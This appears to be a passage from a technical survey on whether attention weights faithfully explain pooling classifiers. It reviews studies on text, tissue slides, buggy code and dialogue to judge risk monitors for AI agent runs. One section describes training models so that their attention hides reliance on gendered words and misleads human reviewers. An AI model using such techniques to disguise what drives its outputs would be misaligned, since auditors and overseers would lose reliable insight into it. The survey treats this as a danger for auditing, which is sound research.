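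"Attention is not not Explanation" replaced the learned weights with uniform ones and retrained the model. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. The paper comments that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Shuffling weights that a model doesn't need will have little effect, so these two datasets cannot support Jain and Wallace's argument from substituted weights. The poor correlations need a different explanation, however, because AG News had correlations of 0.35 to 0.42, similar to those for the film reviews.

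Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For discharge notes of patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between models, so the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less impressive. On short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the weights were stable, and the alternatives went well beyond ordinary variation. The diabetes result suggests that the step a risk model highlights in a safe run may also depend on the model's random starting values.

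Another test used the trained BiLSTM's attention weights, frozen, in a simpler model that processes each word on its own. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this model. The table gives F1 scores for the word-by-word model, with the BiLSTM's scores in the first two rows.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
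| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This weakens the view that trained weights are arbitrary. It also counts against treating alternative weights as equally good explanations, because weights from a model trained to differ from the original did badly on three of the four datasets. But the BiLSTM computes its weights from the whole text, so they could encode its prediction in the way Bai and colleagues describe, and the simpler model could learn to decode it. Even if that doesn't happen,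 the test shows only that the heavily weighted words are useful to a second model, and the BiLSTM's own score might depend on something else.

The adversarial weights in the last row come from their remaining test, in which they trained a complete second network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, its loss is

$$|\theta_a - \theta_b| - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_a \parallel \boldsymbol{\alpha}_b),$$

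where $\theta_b$ and $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_b$ are the original model's predicted probability and attention weights, and $\theta_a$ and $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_a$ are those of the new model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two sets of weights move apart. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the training values different weights over matching predictions. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this one has to find a single set of parameters that works for every text.

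How well the adversarial training succeeded depended on the data. On IMDB, one adversarial network's attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, which is near the maximum, while its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average and its F1 was 0.905. On the diabetes notes, F1 stayed at 0.775 with a divergence of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 with a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace greatly exaggerated how easily the weights can change. They also confirm that such changes are possible, so for these recurrent models, good predictions across a whole dataset do not determine the attention weights.

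### Removing sentences from hierarchical networks

The hierarchical attention network closely resembles a risk model. It pools word vectors into a vector for each sentence, then pools the sentence vectors into a document vector, which a linear layer turns into class scores. If we treat each sentence as a step, the second half of the network is a risk model with several output classes.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained such networks on four datasets to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict the star ratings of reviews from IMDB (ten classes), Amazon and Yelp (five classes each). The average text length ranged from 4.3 sentences on Amazon to 16.2 on IMDB, which is short compared with agent runs. In the standard version, recurrent encoders mix information between the words in each sentence, and then between sentences, before the final pooling.

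To remove a sentence, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and reran only the final layer. This is the operation behind the removal formula, applied to each class score. They rescaled because otherwise the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred when the final layer was trained. They did not rerun the encoders, so the vectors of neighbouring sentences kept any information they had taken from the removed sentence. Their test therefore measures only whether the weights rank the sentence vectors correctly, which is easier than ranking the original sentences correctly.

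They first removed the sentence with the largest weight and compared the effect with that of removing another sentence at random. Removing the top sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more. In the exceptions, the two sentences usually had similar weights. However, the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 larger.

In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In 7.6% to 12.2%, only removing the top sentence changed it. Serrano and Smith found it surprising that removing the top sentence so often left the class unchanged, because these networks usually attend to ten or fewer sentences. They think repetition is part of the reason. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

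They therefore also removed sentences one after another, in ranked order, until the verdict changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with random ranking, ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and ranking by the product of that gradient and the weight.

When the final layer is linear, the gradient ranking orders sentences by their readout for the predicted class minus their average readout over all classes, with the average weighted by the predicted probabilities. When a two-class risk model of this kind predicts "risky", the gradient ranking orders steps by their readouts, and the product ranking orders them by their contributions.

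An invented run shows how much the ranking can matter. Its four steps have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and readouts of −1, −1, 6 and −1. The score is 0.4, which a model with a threshold of zero classifies as risky. Removing steps in order of attention raises the score to 1.33 and then to 3.67, and the classification changes only with the third removal. Removing them in order of readout or contribution changes the classification with the first removal.

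Serrano and Smith trained 16 models with encoders that mix words or sentences, including "flat" networks that pool over all the words of a text at once. In every model, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the verdict outnumbered texts where the attention ranking needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten models, the gradient ranking needed fewer for more than half of the texts. The product ranking often needed slightly fewer than the gradient ranking. The attention ranking usually did better than the random order, but in many texts the verdict changed only after the removals had reached sentences or words with small weights.

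The result is different when only the top-ranked sentence or word is removed. In all 24 models that Serrano and Smith trained, including those without encoders, removing the top item by the product of attention weight and gradient changed the verdict more often than removing the top item by attention weight. But in 14 of the 24, removing the top item by gradient alone, which may have a tiny weight, changed the verdict less often than removing the top item by attention weight. If a risk model's display can highlight only one step, these results favour the step with the largest contribution over the one with the largest weight or the largest readout.

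Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoders were spreading each word's information through the whole text, so they also tested convolutional encoders, which mix a word only with its close neighbours, and networks with no encoder. With convolutional encoders, the decision changed after fewer removals, though the difference was much smaller for hierarchical networks than for flat ones. With no encoder, the fraction of items they had to remove fell sharply. Attention then ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better, and ranking by the product of the two still often required the fewest removals. Removing the encoders also reduced accuracy. The hierarchical network without encoders classified 73.1% of Yahoo questions correctly, compared with 74.6% for the recurrent version, and 51.2% of Amazon reviews, compared with 56.9%.

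### Training a model to hide what it uses

Serrano and Smith changed attention weights after training, as Jain and Wallace had. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, objected that a trained model never produces such weights, so nobody would rely on them as explanations. They wanted models whose real weights were misleading. They chose a set of words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss,

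$$-\lambda \log(1 - A),$$

where $A$ is the total attention weight on those words. The penalty is zero when the words get no attention and grows without limit as $A$ approaches one.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed some of the data so that gender became a strong clue. They tested a BiLSTM, versions of BERT, and an embedding model that pools the word vectors without mixing them first. The embedding model is the closest of the three to a risk model that embeds each step separately. It classified 96.3% of biographies correctly and gave gendered words 51.4% of its attention. With the penalty, it classified 96.2% correctly and gave those words 1.3%. It reached only 93.8% when the data contained no gendered words, so the penalised model must still have been using them.

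Three graduate students looked at biographies with highlighted words and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the ordinary BiLSTM's predictions and for none of the penalised one's, and so did not notice that the penalised model's highlights were misleading. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4. The misleading highlights scored 2.67, close to the 3.00 for the ordinary ones, because they still marked relevant words such as "medicine". Adversarial weights of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained scored 1.00, because they often put nearly all the weight on one uninformative word.

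After training with the penalty, the models still used the gendered words, but in different ways. Pruthi and colleagues tested this by setting the pronouns' attention weights to zero on biographies that they had labelled as male or female purely from the pronouns. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the texts correctly, because its encoder had moved the information to neighbouring words. The embedding model's accuracy fell to about 50%, because it had still relied on the pronouns themselves. Their total attention weight was only 0.8%, but training had compensated by making their vectors much longer.

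Pooling multiplies each step's readout by its attention weight, so a step with a weight of 0.008 needs a readout of 500 to add 4 to the score. That step would appear near the top of a display of contributions but would be hidden in a display of attention weights. Hiding a step this way is harder if the developer uses a fixed sentence encoder, because training then can't lengthen the vectors of chosen steps. Training could still enlarge the scorer's column $\mathbf{c}$, but that multiplies the readouts of all steps by the same factor.

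Penalizing attention to the relevant words sometimes made the embedding model less accurate. When each film review was paired with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia and the penalty applied to every word of the review, the model's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, roughly chance. The review contained the information needed for classification and made up nearly half of the words. BERT, a much larger model, showed almost no attention to the review and kept an accuracy above 90%.

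An ordinary developer has no reason to add such a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that attention weights are usually misleading. The result matters most when the developer and the reviewer have different interests. An auditor who sees only the attention weights of a vendor's risk model could not tell whether the vendor had trained it to hide its reliance on an embarrassing feature.

### Attention as a gate

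Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They argue that when the input is a single text, attention is merely a gate. A gate multiplies each vector by a number computed from that vector, and attention pooling does the same with weights that sum to one. In their view, such weights do not give the reasons for a prediction. They expect attention to be informative only when it also depends on something outside the text, such as a question about it. Their argument would also apply to ordinary attention pooling over a transcript.

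To test this, Vashishth and colleagues replaced the learned weights either throughout training and use or only after training. With a hierarchical network on IMDB, uniform weights throughout raised accuracy by 0.2 points, but imposing them on a model trained with learned weights lowered it by 6.5 points. On Yelp, the same changes lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 8.0 points, and shuffling the learned weights lowered it by 10.7 points. They stress that these losses are small compared with those on tasks with two texts. On SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, uniform weights throughout lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%.

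The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second text affects the result of a two-text model only through the attention weights. Attention averages the vectors of the first text, and the classifier receives only that average. With uniform weights, the model must classify how two sentences are related with no information about one of them, and 33.9% is about what guessing among three answers would give. The experiment therefore shows that the weights carry necessary information about the second text, but not that they identify the words responsible for the answer.

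The results for single texts could also mean that a model trained with attention depends on it, even though a model given uniform attention weights from the start can learn to do without it. A highlight describes the trained model, so the losses of 6.5 to 10.7 points are the more relevant ones. Attention can still be informative if it acts as a gate, since a step whose gate is nearly closed can add little to a linear score unless its readout is very large.

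Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews, people said yes in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights. Shuffling reduced the model's accuracy only from 91% to 84%, so its predictions mostly did not depend on the weights that people had usually found sensible. On a question-answering task, shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%.

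### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

The studies disagree partly because they assume different things about what an explanation must do. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the assumptions behind the tests. Adversarial training rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that gives different explanations for two such models is unfaithful. The assumption is doubtful because Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial network has its own encoder and scorer, and may have learned to use other words. In that case, each network's weights could be faithful to that network.

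Removal tests, such as Serrano and Smith's, assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Contributions are not independent when evidence is repeated or when two steps are dangerous only together. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using human judgement to measure faithfulness. Human judges don't know how the model reasoned, or they would not need an explanation, so their approval can only measure plausibility. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. Similarly,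 highlighted steps might help reviewers catch more risky runs even if the risk scores depended on other steps.

They mainly object that researchers keep looking for counterexamples. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it must fail on some inputs, and one failure is weak evidence of how useful the method is. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. For a risk model, this would mean reporting how often the highlighted step affects the score, separately for risky and safe runs and for long and short ones. A developer might then find the highlights reliable for data leaks but not for mistaken payments.

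### From words and sentences to agent steps

Several of the worst results for attention came from recurrent encoders. The BiLSTM's attention had low correlations with other measures of importance, and it could give the pronouns little weight because their neighbours carried the same information. In Serrano and Smith's networks, attention did much worse than gradients only when an encoder mixed the words or sentences first. A risk model that embeds each step separately with a sentence encoder avoids this problem. The encoder still mixes words within a step, but this does no harm if only whole steps are highlighted.

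Attention weights may also matter more when the model doesn't mix information between words. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments on the diabetes notes, which average 1,858 words, uniform weights lowered the BiLSTM's F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 and the word-by-word model's from 0.699 to 0.404. The BiLSTM can spread a rare clue across many vectors before they are averaged, whereas the simpler model needs a large weight on the clue itself. Long agent runs in which few steps carry evidence resemble these notes more than they resemble film reviews, so attention weights are more likely to be necessary when each step is embedded separately.

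Other problems remain when the steps are separate. Contributions were often a better guide than weights even in networks without encoders, and the embedding model could hide words it used. The weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a step raised or lowered the score. Vashishth and colleagues found the largest weights on "great", "too" and "bad" in a review that called a film great but said it was "too bad" there was no home video. A risk model could likewise give large weights to both a suspicious command and the check that made it safe.

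Embeddings from a language model again mix information between steps, so the highlighted step may come after the step with the relevant content. Pruthi and colleagues saw similar shifts in models that copy or rearrange sequences of words. When they penalized attention to the correct position, the attention sometimes moved one or two positions away. The shift could be larger in a long agent run.

Recent classifiers still use attention in this way. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) predict which laws apply to a legal case. Their model embeds each sentence in the case description separately, ignores the order of the sentences, and learns only from labels for whole cases. For each law, the model computes attention weights by comparing the sentences with the law's text. When it predicts that a law applies, Pawar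 and colleagues treat the sentences with the largest weights as "most responsible" for the prediction. A risk model could work the same way, with a written safety rule in place of each law.

The text of a law is the same in every case, so once training has finished, each law's attention depends only on the sentences of the case. Vashishth and colleagues say attention should depend on a second text, so by their argument this attention is still a gate, even though the model compares the sentences with a law. The model also passes the pooled vectors through a non-linear layer before the final decision, so even a sentence with a small weight could have a large effect.

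Other researchers now test each explanation on the model it is meant to explain. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. It measures faithfulness by masking the words that an explanation ranks as important and recording how the prediction changes.

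## Pooling models for tissue images and program code, where the right regions are known

Pathologists can outline a tumour, and programmers know which line they had to change to fix a bug. Researchers in both fields train pooling models with a single label per slide or program, and can then check whether the largest weights fall on the tumour or the faulty line. Experiments on text classifiers mostly compare attention weights with the model's own behaviour instead, because nobody can say for certain which words make a film review negative.

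### Digit sets as the favourable case

The digit sets of Ilse and colleagues suit attention pooling about as well as any data could, because a nine is recognizable whatever else is in the set and the model embeds each image separately. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the weights do on two harder digit tasks taken from *xMIL* (Hense and colleagues, 2024).

In the first task, Four Bags, the label depends on whether a set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In the second, Adjacent Pairs, a set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 counts as evidence only if the set also has a 3. A digit can support one class and oppose another, as an 8 supports "8 only" and opposes "9 only". The table shows how well several rankings pick out these digits, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. A good ranking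 puts supporting digits first and opposing digits last, and the columns for both kinds average the scores for the two.

| How the images are ranked | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, both kinds | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Attention weights, ordinary model | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Score of each image alone, ordinary model | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
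| Attention weights, counterfactual training | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

On Four Bags, the ordinary weights find the supporting digits well but fail on the opposing ones. Their average score of 53.1 implies a score of about 19 for opposing digits, worse than the 32 of a random ranking. This is probably because the model has one set of weights for all classes, so 8s and 9s get large weights for every class.

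The third row comes from running the same trained model on one image at a time. A lone image has a weight of 1, so with a linear scorer the result is its readout plus the constant. Readouts identify the supporting digits as well as the weights do, and they also identify the opposing ones. Anyone with an ordinary pooling model can compute readouts without retraining.

Adjacent Pairs has the same structure as the genome and resistance requests, where neither step is dangerous without the other. Attention pooling gives a 4 the same raw value whether or not the set contains a 3, so it also highlights 4s that have no bearing on the label. Its weights beat a random ranking of the supporting digits by 23 points here, compared with 56 on Four Bags.

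Hense and colleagues favour layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. On three synthetic tasks and four tissue datasets, they found it explained pooling models better than earlier methods, including attention.

### Training a second set of weights

The last row of the table belongs to the method that Chraki and colleagues propose. They add a second attention layer, with its own parameters, to an ordinary pooling model. Both layers use the same embeddings and the same scorer, so their predictions can differ only through the weights. If $u_k$ and $u'_k$ are the raw attention values from the two layers, and $F$ and $F'$ are the resulting class scores, the training loss is

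$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(F, Y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(F - F', Y) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |u_k - u'_k| ,$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, computed after a softmax over the classes. The second term rewards the second layer for giving the correct class less support than the first layer does. The third keeps the raw values of the two layers close, and in another version Chraki and colleagues replace it with a cosine distance. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two added terms. After training, the first layer should highlight evidence for the label and the second should highlight evidence against it.

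Chraki and colleagues also work out which raw values the second layer should change. For a linear scorer with a single risk score $S$, their result becomes

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial u_k} = a_k (s_k - S) .$$

The right-hand side is the numerator of the removal formula. For steps 1 to 4 of the worked example, it equals −0.24, 0.65, −0.34 and −0.07. The same small reduction in raw value therefore lowers the score most when applied to step 2, although step 1 has the largest weight. The second layer learns to approximate a quantity that a developer could calculate directly from an ordinary model with a linear scorer.

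The training changes the attention weights. On BRACS, a set of breast biopsies, the first layer's attention had a correlation of 0.69 with an ordinary model's. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much attention differs between two ordinary models that start from different random values.

The evidence that the new weights are more faithful is also weak when accuracy is similar. On Four Bags, the AUC rose only from 99.1 to 99.6 out of 100, and the score for supporting digits stayed at 86.8. Only the score for opposing digits rose, and that ranking comes from the second layer. It was also only slightly better than the ranking from single-image scores (89.7 compared with 87.7). On Adjacent Pairs, the new weights did find supporting digits better, but the AUC also rose from 85.7 to 94.1, so the improvement may come from a better model.

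Chraki and colleagues also deleted patches from breast cancer slides in order of importance. The probability of the predicted class fell smoothly for their model but not for the ordinary one, and the two models had almost the same accuracy. But they ranked the ordinary model's patches by attention weight and their own model's patches by the difference between its two layers, so the smoother curve could be due to the ranking rule rather than the training. A fair test would also rank the ordinary model's patches by $a_k(s_k - S)$.

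### Tumours in lymph-node slides

CAMELYON-16 is a set of lymph-node slides, some of which contain metastases that pathologists have outlined. A slide yields about 9,000 patches on average, and tumour usually covers a small part of the tissue. In *DTFD-MIL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary attention pooling model on the slide labels and compared its attention map with a map of the patches' tumour probabilities.

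They derive the patch probabilities from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to show which parts of a photograph an image classifier responds to. With a linear scorer, this gives each patch's contribution to each class, $a_k s_k$, which a softmax over the classes turns into a probability. So the comparison is between weights and contributions, as in the work of Javed and colleagues.

In the five slide regions that Zhang and colleagues show, the derived probabilities follow the tumour outlines more closely than the attention weights do. In slides without tumours, the attention maps always had strong false highlights, and the strongest were in neutral or even blank areas. The derived probabilities correctly marked most of these highlighted areas as negative.

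Part of this contrast comes from how Zhang and colleagues drew the maps. They rescaled each slide's attention weights to run from 0 to 1, which guarantees a full-strength highlight in every slide. If a safe agent run had 24 steps with weights between 0.040 and 0.043, the same rescaling would show one step as brightly as the highest-weighted step of a risky run. They also left out patches with derived probabilities around 0.5. These include any patch with a tiny attention weight, since its contribution is close to zero whatever its readout. The comparison is by eye and has no localisation score.

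Another of their experiments favours the attention weights. They split each slide at random into five groups of patches, picked one patch from each group, and trained a second pooling model on the picks. Picking the patch with the largest attention weight gave an AUC of 0.945, while picking the one with the highest tumour probability gave 0.907. Adding the patch with the lowest tumour probability raised the 0.907 to 0.941. Large weights apparently mark patches that help the classifier decide either for or against a tumour, which makes them useful for prediction but unreliable for locating tumours.

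Attention is a much better guide on this dataset with more recent embeddings. Chraki and colleagues used UNI, an encoder pretrained on tissue images, and scored attention against patch labels taken from the tumour outlines. Ordinary attention pooling reached a localisation score of 93.2 out of 100 and an AUC of 98.7, compared with an AUC of 85.4 for the same kind of model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Javed and colleagues had found a much poorer match between attention weights and a pathologist's outlines. The encoder probably explains much of the difference, though the studies also trained and evaluated their models differently. A high localisation score doesn't rule out false highlights in healthy slides, because the score is based on precision-recall curves, which can only be calculated for slides with at least one tumour patch.

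Accurate classification did not guarantee good localisation. TransMIL, which lets patches exchange information through self-attention before it classifies the slide, had an AUC of 99.9 but a localisation score of 28.2. TransMIL computes its attention approximately, and Chraki and colleagues caution that the maps they extract from it are proxies. The low localisation score may therefore come partly from the extraction, but self-attention may also have moved the evidence out of the tumour patches' embeddings.

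### Deleting patches when the evidence repeats

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, tested whether a model's predictions depend on its top-ranked patches. They did not use tumour outlines, so their results concern faithfulness only. Their models distinguished two types of lung cancer from slides that an initial filter had cut to at most 1,024 patches. The researchers deleted the top 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 patches and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell. Their summary score is the area under the curve of this fall against the number of patches deleted, divided by 256. A higher score means that the predictions depend more on the top-ranked patches.

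Ordinary attention pooling scored 0.0736. MHIM-MIL, which hides the easiest patches during training so that the model learns from harder ones, scored 0.0537. TransMIL scored only 0.0003, but Jung and colleagues ranked its patches by the dot product between each patch's final vector and the summary vector the model uses for its prediction, not by attention, so this score is little evidence about attention weights. When they trained a small separate network to rank the patches for the same frozen TransMIL, the score rose to 0.0274, though it varied widely between training runs. At least part of the near-zero result was therefore due to the dot-product ranking.

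These figures are also low because many patches in a slide carry the same evidence. With just 32 randomly chosen patches per slide, TransMIL had an AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.974 with all patches. Deleting a few dozen patches has little effect if hundreds of equally good ones remain. Even for ordinary attention pooling, deleting the 16 patches with the largest weights lowered the probability of the correct class by only 0.023 on average, and deleting 256 lowered it by 0.116.

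The same patches look much more important when they are the model's only input. Jung and colleagues also started from an empty slide and added patches in order of attention weight. The ordinary model reached 90% confidence in the correct class on about 92% of lung slides, and on those it needed an average of 2.65 patches. Its top patches were enough for a prediction, even though it could make the prediction without them. If ten steps of an agent run mention a data leak, the highlighted step could likewise be sufficient evidence for a high risk score without being necessary.

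The size of the deletion effect depends heavily on the dataset. ASMIL, another model whose patches were ranked by its own attention, scored 0.0087 on lung slides, 0.1681 on prostate slides and −0.0054 on breast slides. The negative score means that deleting the top patches slightly raised the probability of the correct class. A deletion score for a risk model would therefore be hard to interpret without the effect of deleting random steps from the same runs.

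### Models that detect safety instead of danger

Attention weights can also mislead when the model has learned the labelling rule backwards. Under the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, a group is negative unless it contains a positive item. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tested five prominent deep models on synthetic datasets designed as unit tests for this assumption. All five violated it, because they could learn to label a group positive by default and switch to negative when a particular negative item was present.

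The arithmetic of pooling also allows this. Suppose the constant $b$ is 2, a step that asks the user for confirmation has a readout of −10, and all other steps have a readout of 0. A run without a confirmation has a score of 2, which gives a risk probability of 0.88. If a confirmation gets half the weight, the score falls to −3 and the probability to 0.05. In the safe run, the display correctly highlights the confirmation, which lowered the score. In the risky run, some step still has the largest weight, but removing it leaves the score at 2 because every readout is 0.

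For the agent that transfers money without confirming the account, this rule would even be correct. The risk score would be high for a good reason, but the highlighted step would be irrelevant. Examining the constant and the readouts along with the weights would reveal the problem.

### Finding the faulty line in a program

*Where's the Bug?* (Stein, Wayne and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel to agent transcripts, because its model reads text through a language model. The model, called the Bug Attention Probe, is a single transformer layer that takes the internal states of a frozen Llama model with 11 billion parameters. It learns only from programs labelled as buggy or clean. To locate a bug, Stein, Wayne and colleagues take the attention from the last token to every token, average it over the layer's attention heads, add it up within each line, and highlight the line with the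 largest total.

The table gives the share of buggy programs in which the top-ranked line was faulty. GridLoc, an earlier probe that learns attention weights with a recurrent network, was the best alternative on average.

| Dataset | Kind of bug | Average lines | Random line | GridLoc | Bug Attention Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Python | Syntax errors | 9.3 | 0.100 | 0.498 | 0.575 |
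| GitHub-Java | Syntax errors | 19.3 | 0.134 | 0.206 | 0.568 |
| DeepFix (C) | Beginners' syntax errors | 26.3 | 0.038 | 0.332 | 0.481 |
| Defects4J (Java) | Real bugs with known fixes | 35.8 | 0.144 | 0.291 | 0.334 |
| ManySStuBs4J (Java) | Small mistakes in logic | 15.5 | 0.124 | 0.339 | 0.291 |
| TSSB-3M (Python) | Small mistakes in logic | 24.8 | 0.069 | 0.262 | 0.237 |
| Juliet-C | Security weaknesses | 44.7 | 0.058 | 0.039 | 0.217 |
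| Juliet-Java | Security weaknesses | 62.5 | 0.025 | 0.158 | 0.096 |
| Average | | | 0.087 | 0.266 | 0.350 |

The probe is four times as accurate as a random guess, and about 32% better than GridLoc by these averages (the paper states 34.6%). Attention trained on whole-program labels can therefore learn a good deal about where bugs are, but the highlighted line is wrong about two times in three. Accuracy is highest for syntax errors, where a missing semicolon or bracket is often visible in the line itself, and much lower for mistakes that depend on what the program is supposed to do.

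Stein and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each program's last token and applied it to every token. The classifier averaged 0.202. This approach resembles ranking by readouts, so learned attention did better than readouts here, unlike on the digit sets. However, the classifier never saw the earlier tokens in training, which may have put it at a disadvantage. LLMAO, which learns from labels for individual lines, averaged only 0.126 with the same Llama model. Stein and colleagues note that datasets with line labels tend to be small or noisy. GPT-4o averaged 0.181 when they asked it for the faulty line, but it dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

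Training a model to detect bugs doesn't always make its attention useful for locating them. Stein and colleagues also tested WELL, which fine-tunes the language model itself on the buggy and clean labels and then reads the attention in its last layer. With Llama, WELL averaged 0.067, below the random baseline, and almost always picked the first line. Llama's tokens can attend only to earlier ones, and language models of this kind often place a lot of attention on the first token, whatever it contains. With CodeBERT, whose tokens can also attend to later ones, WELL averaged 0.226. The Bug Attention Probe avoids relying on the language model's built-in attention weights by training a new attention layer on top of the frozen model.

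Adding up attention within a line introduces its own bias toward long lines. If every token had the same weight, the longest line would rank first. A risk model that pools over tokens and adds up their weights for each step would have the same bias. With equal weights, a search that returns a long page would outrank a short command to delete a file. Comparing the probe with a rule that always picks the longest line would show how much this bias matters.

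Stein and colleagues define a bug's location as the line or lines whose modification would remove it. This is close to the definition of a decisive step, so their results are more relevant to causes than the tumour maps are. But editing one line of a program leaves the other lines unchanged. If an agent had acted differently at step 2, its later steps might also have been different, and the transcript doesn't record what they would have been.

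### Why the weights succeed in some cases, and what agent runs share

Attention finds tumours in lymph nodes partly because the model performs poorly without it. In Chraki and colleagues' experiments, mean pooling had an AUC of 62.5 on the lymph node dataset CAMELYON-16, and attention pooling had 98.7. On lung cancer the figures were 96.9 and 97.6. When mean pooling works nearly as well, training does little to push attention towards any particular region. Agent failures seem more like the lymph node case, since Baidya and colleagues found relevant evidence in only a small share of turns. A developer can check whether a risk model depends on attention by retraining it with uniform weights, a test Wiegreffe and Pinter used on their own models.

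Tumour is also the main consistent difference between lymph-node slides with and without a metastasis, because both consist mostly of the same healthy tissue. Defects4J records the commit that fixed each bug, and its training set has as many clean methods as buggy ones. If the clean methods are the repaired versions, each pair differs only in the lines the fix changed. Risky and safe agent runs may differ in many other ways, such as the tools available or the type of request, and the attention weights can concentrate on any of these differences. The office agent's administrator command is an example. Collecting safe and risky runs of the same tasks would remove some of these differences.

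Localisation also works better when an item is recognisable by itself, like a nine, a tumour patch or an unclosed bracket. Some agent steps are too, such as a command that deletes a database. The office agent's choice of the wrong Dana is more like a 4 in Adjacent Pairs, because its meaning depends on another part of the run.

Context in the embeddings could help with such cases, but it also makes the right region harder to locate. TransMIL's low localisation score suggests that this effect can be severe, while the Bug Attention Probe shows that attention over a language model's states can still find some faults. But on Defects4J, all the methods that Stein and colleagues compared, including prompted language models, were close to random for code of 60 lines or more. Agent transcripts are often much longer, although pooling over whole steps leaves fewer candidates than pooling over tokens.

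The number of labelled runs may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The CAMELYON-16 training set has only 270 slides, less than half the number of agent runs that Wang and colleagues collected. But Chraki and colleagues had an encoder that had already learned to represent tissue from many other images. A risk model would need step embeddings that separate dangerous actions from harmless ones equally well. A general sentence encoder may give nearly the same embedding to an email sent to the right Dana and one sent to the wrong Dana.

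## Models that pool over conversation turns and agent steps

Detectors for conversations and agent runs usually let information pass between turns, either in the embeddings or in extra layers before pooling. This context could distinguish an email to the right Dana from one to the wrong Dana, but it also means that the weight on a turn covers information from other turns. Baidya and colleagues; Subramanian, Islam and Khan (*Beyond Unsafe Detection*, 2026); and Hu, Salih and colleagues (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026) all built such detectors and pooled the turns with learned attention weights. None of them reports deleting the highest-weighted turns or comparing those weights with turns that people or other models had marked.

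### A failure monitor for dialogues and agents

Baidya and colleagues built a monitor that warns during a run that the run will probably fail. It learns only from the outcomes of past runs. They tested it on three dialogue datasets and two agent datasets. The last two columns of the table are based on three language models' ratings of the turns in 100 failed runs per dataset.

| Dataset | What happens in a run, and what counts as failure | Runs | Median turns | Turns rated highly relevant | Average position of the first such turn |
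|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | A customer chats with a company's support staff; the issue stays unresolved | 24,128 | 53 | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| BETOLD | A dialogue system books an appointment; the dialogue breaks down | 13,524 | 23 | 5.4% | 84% |
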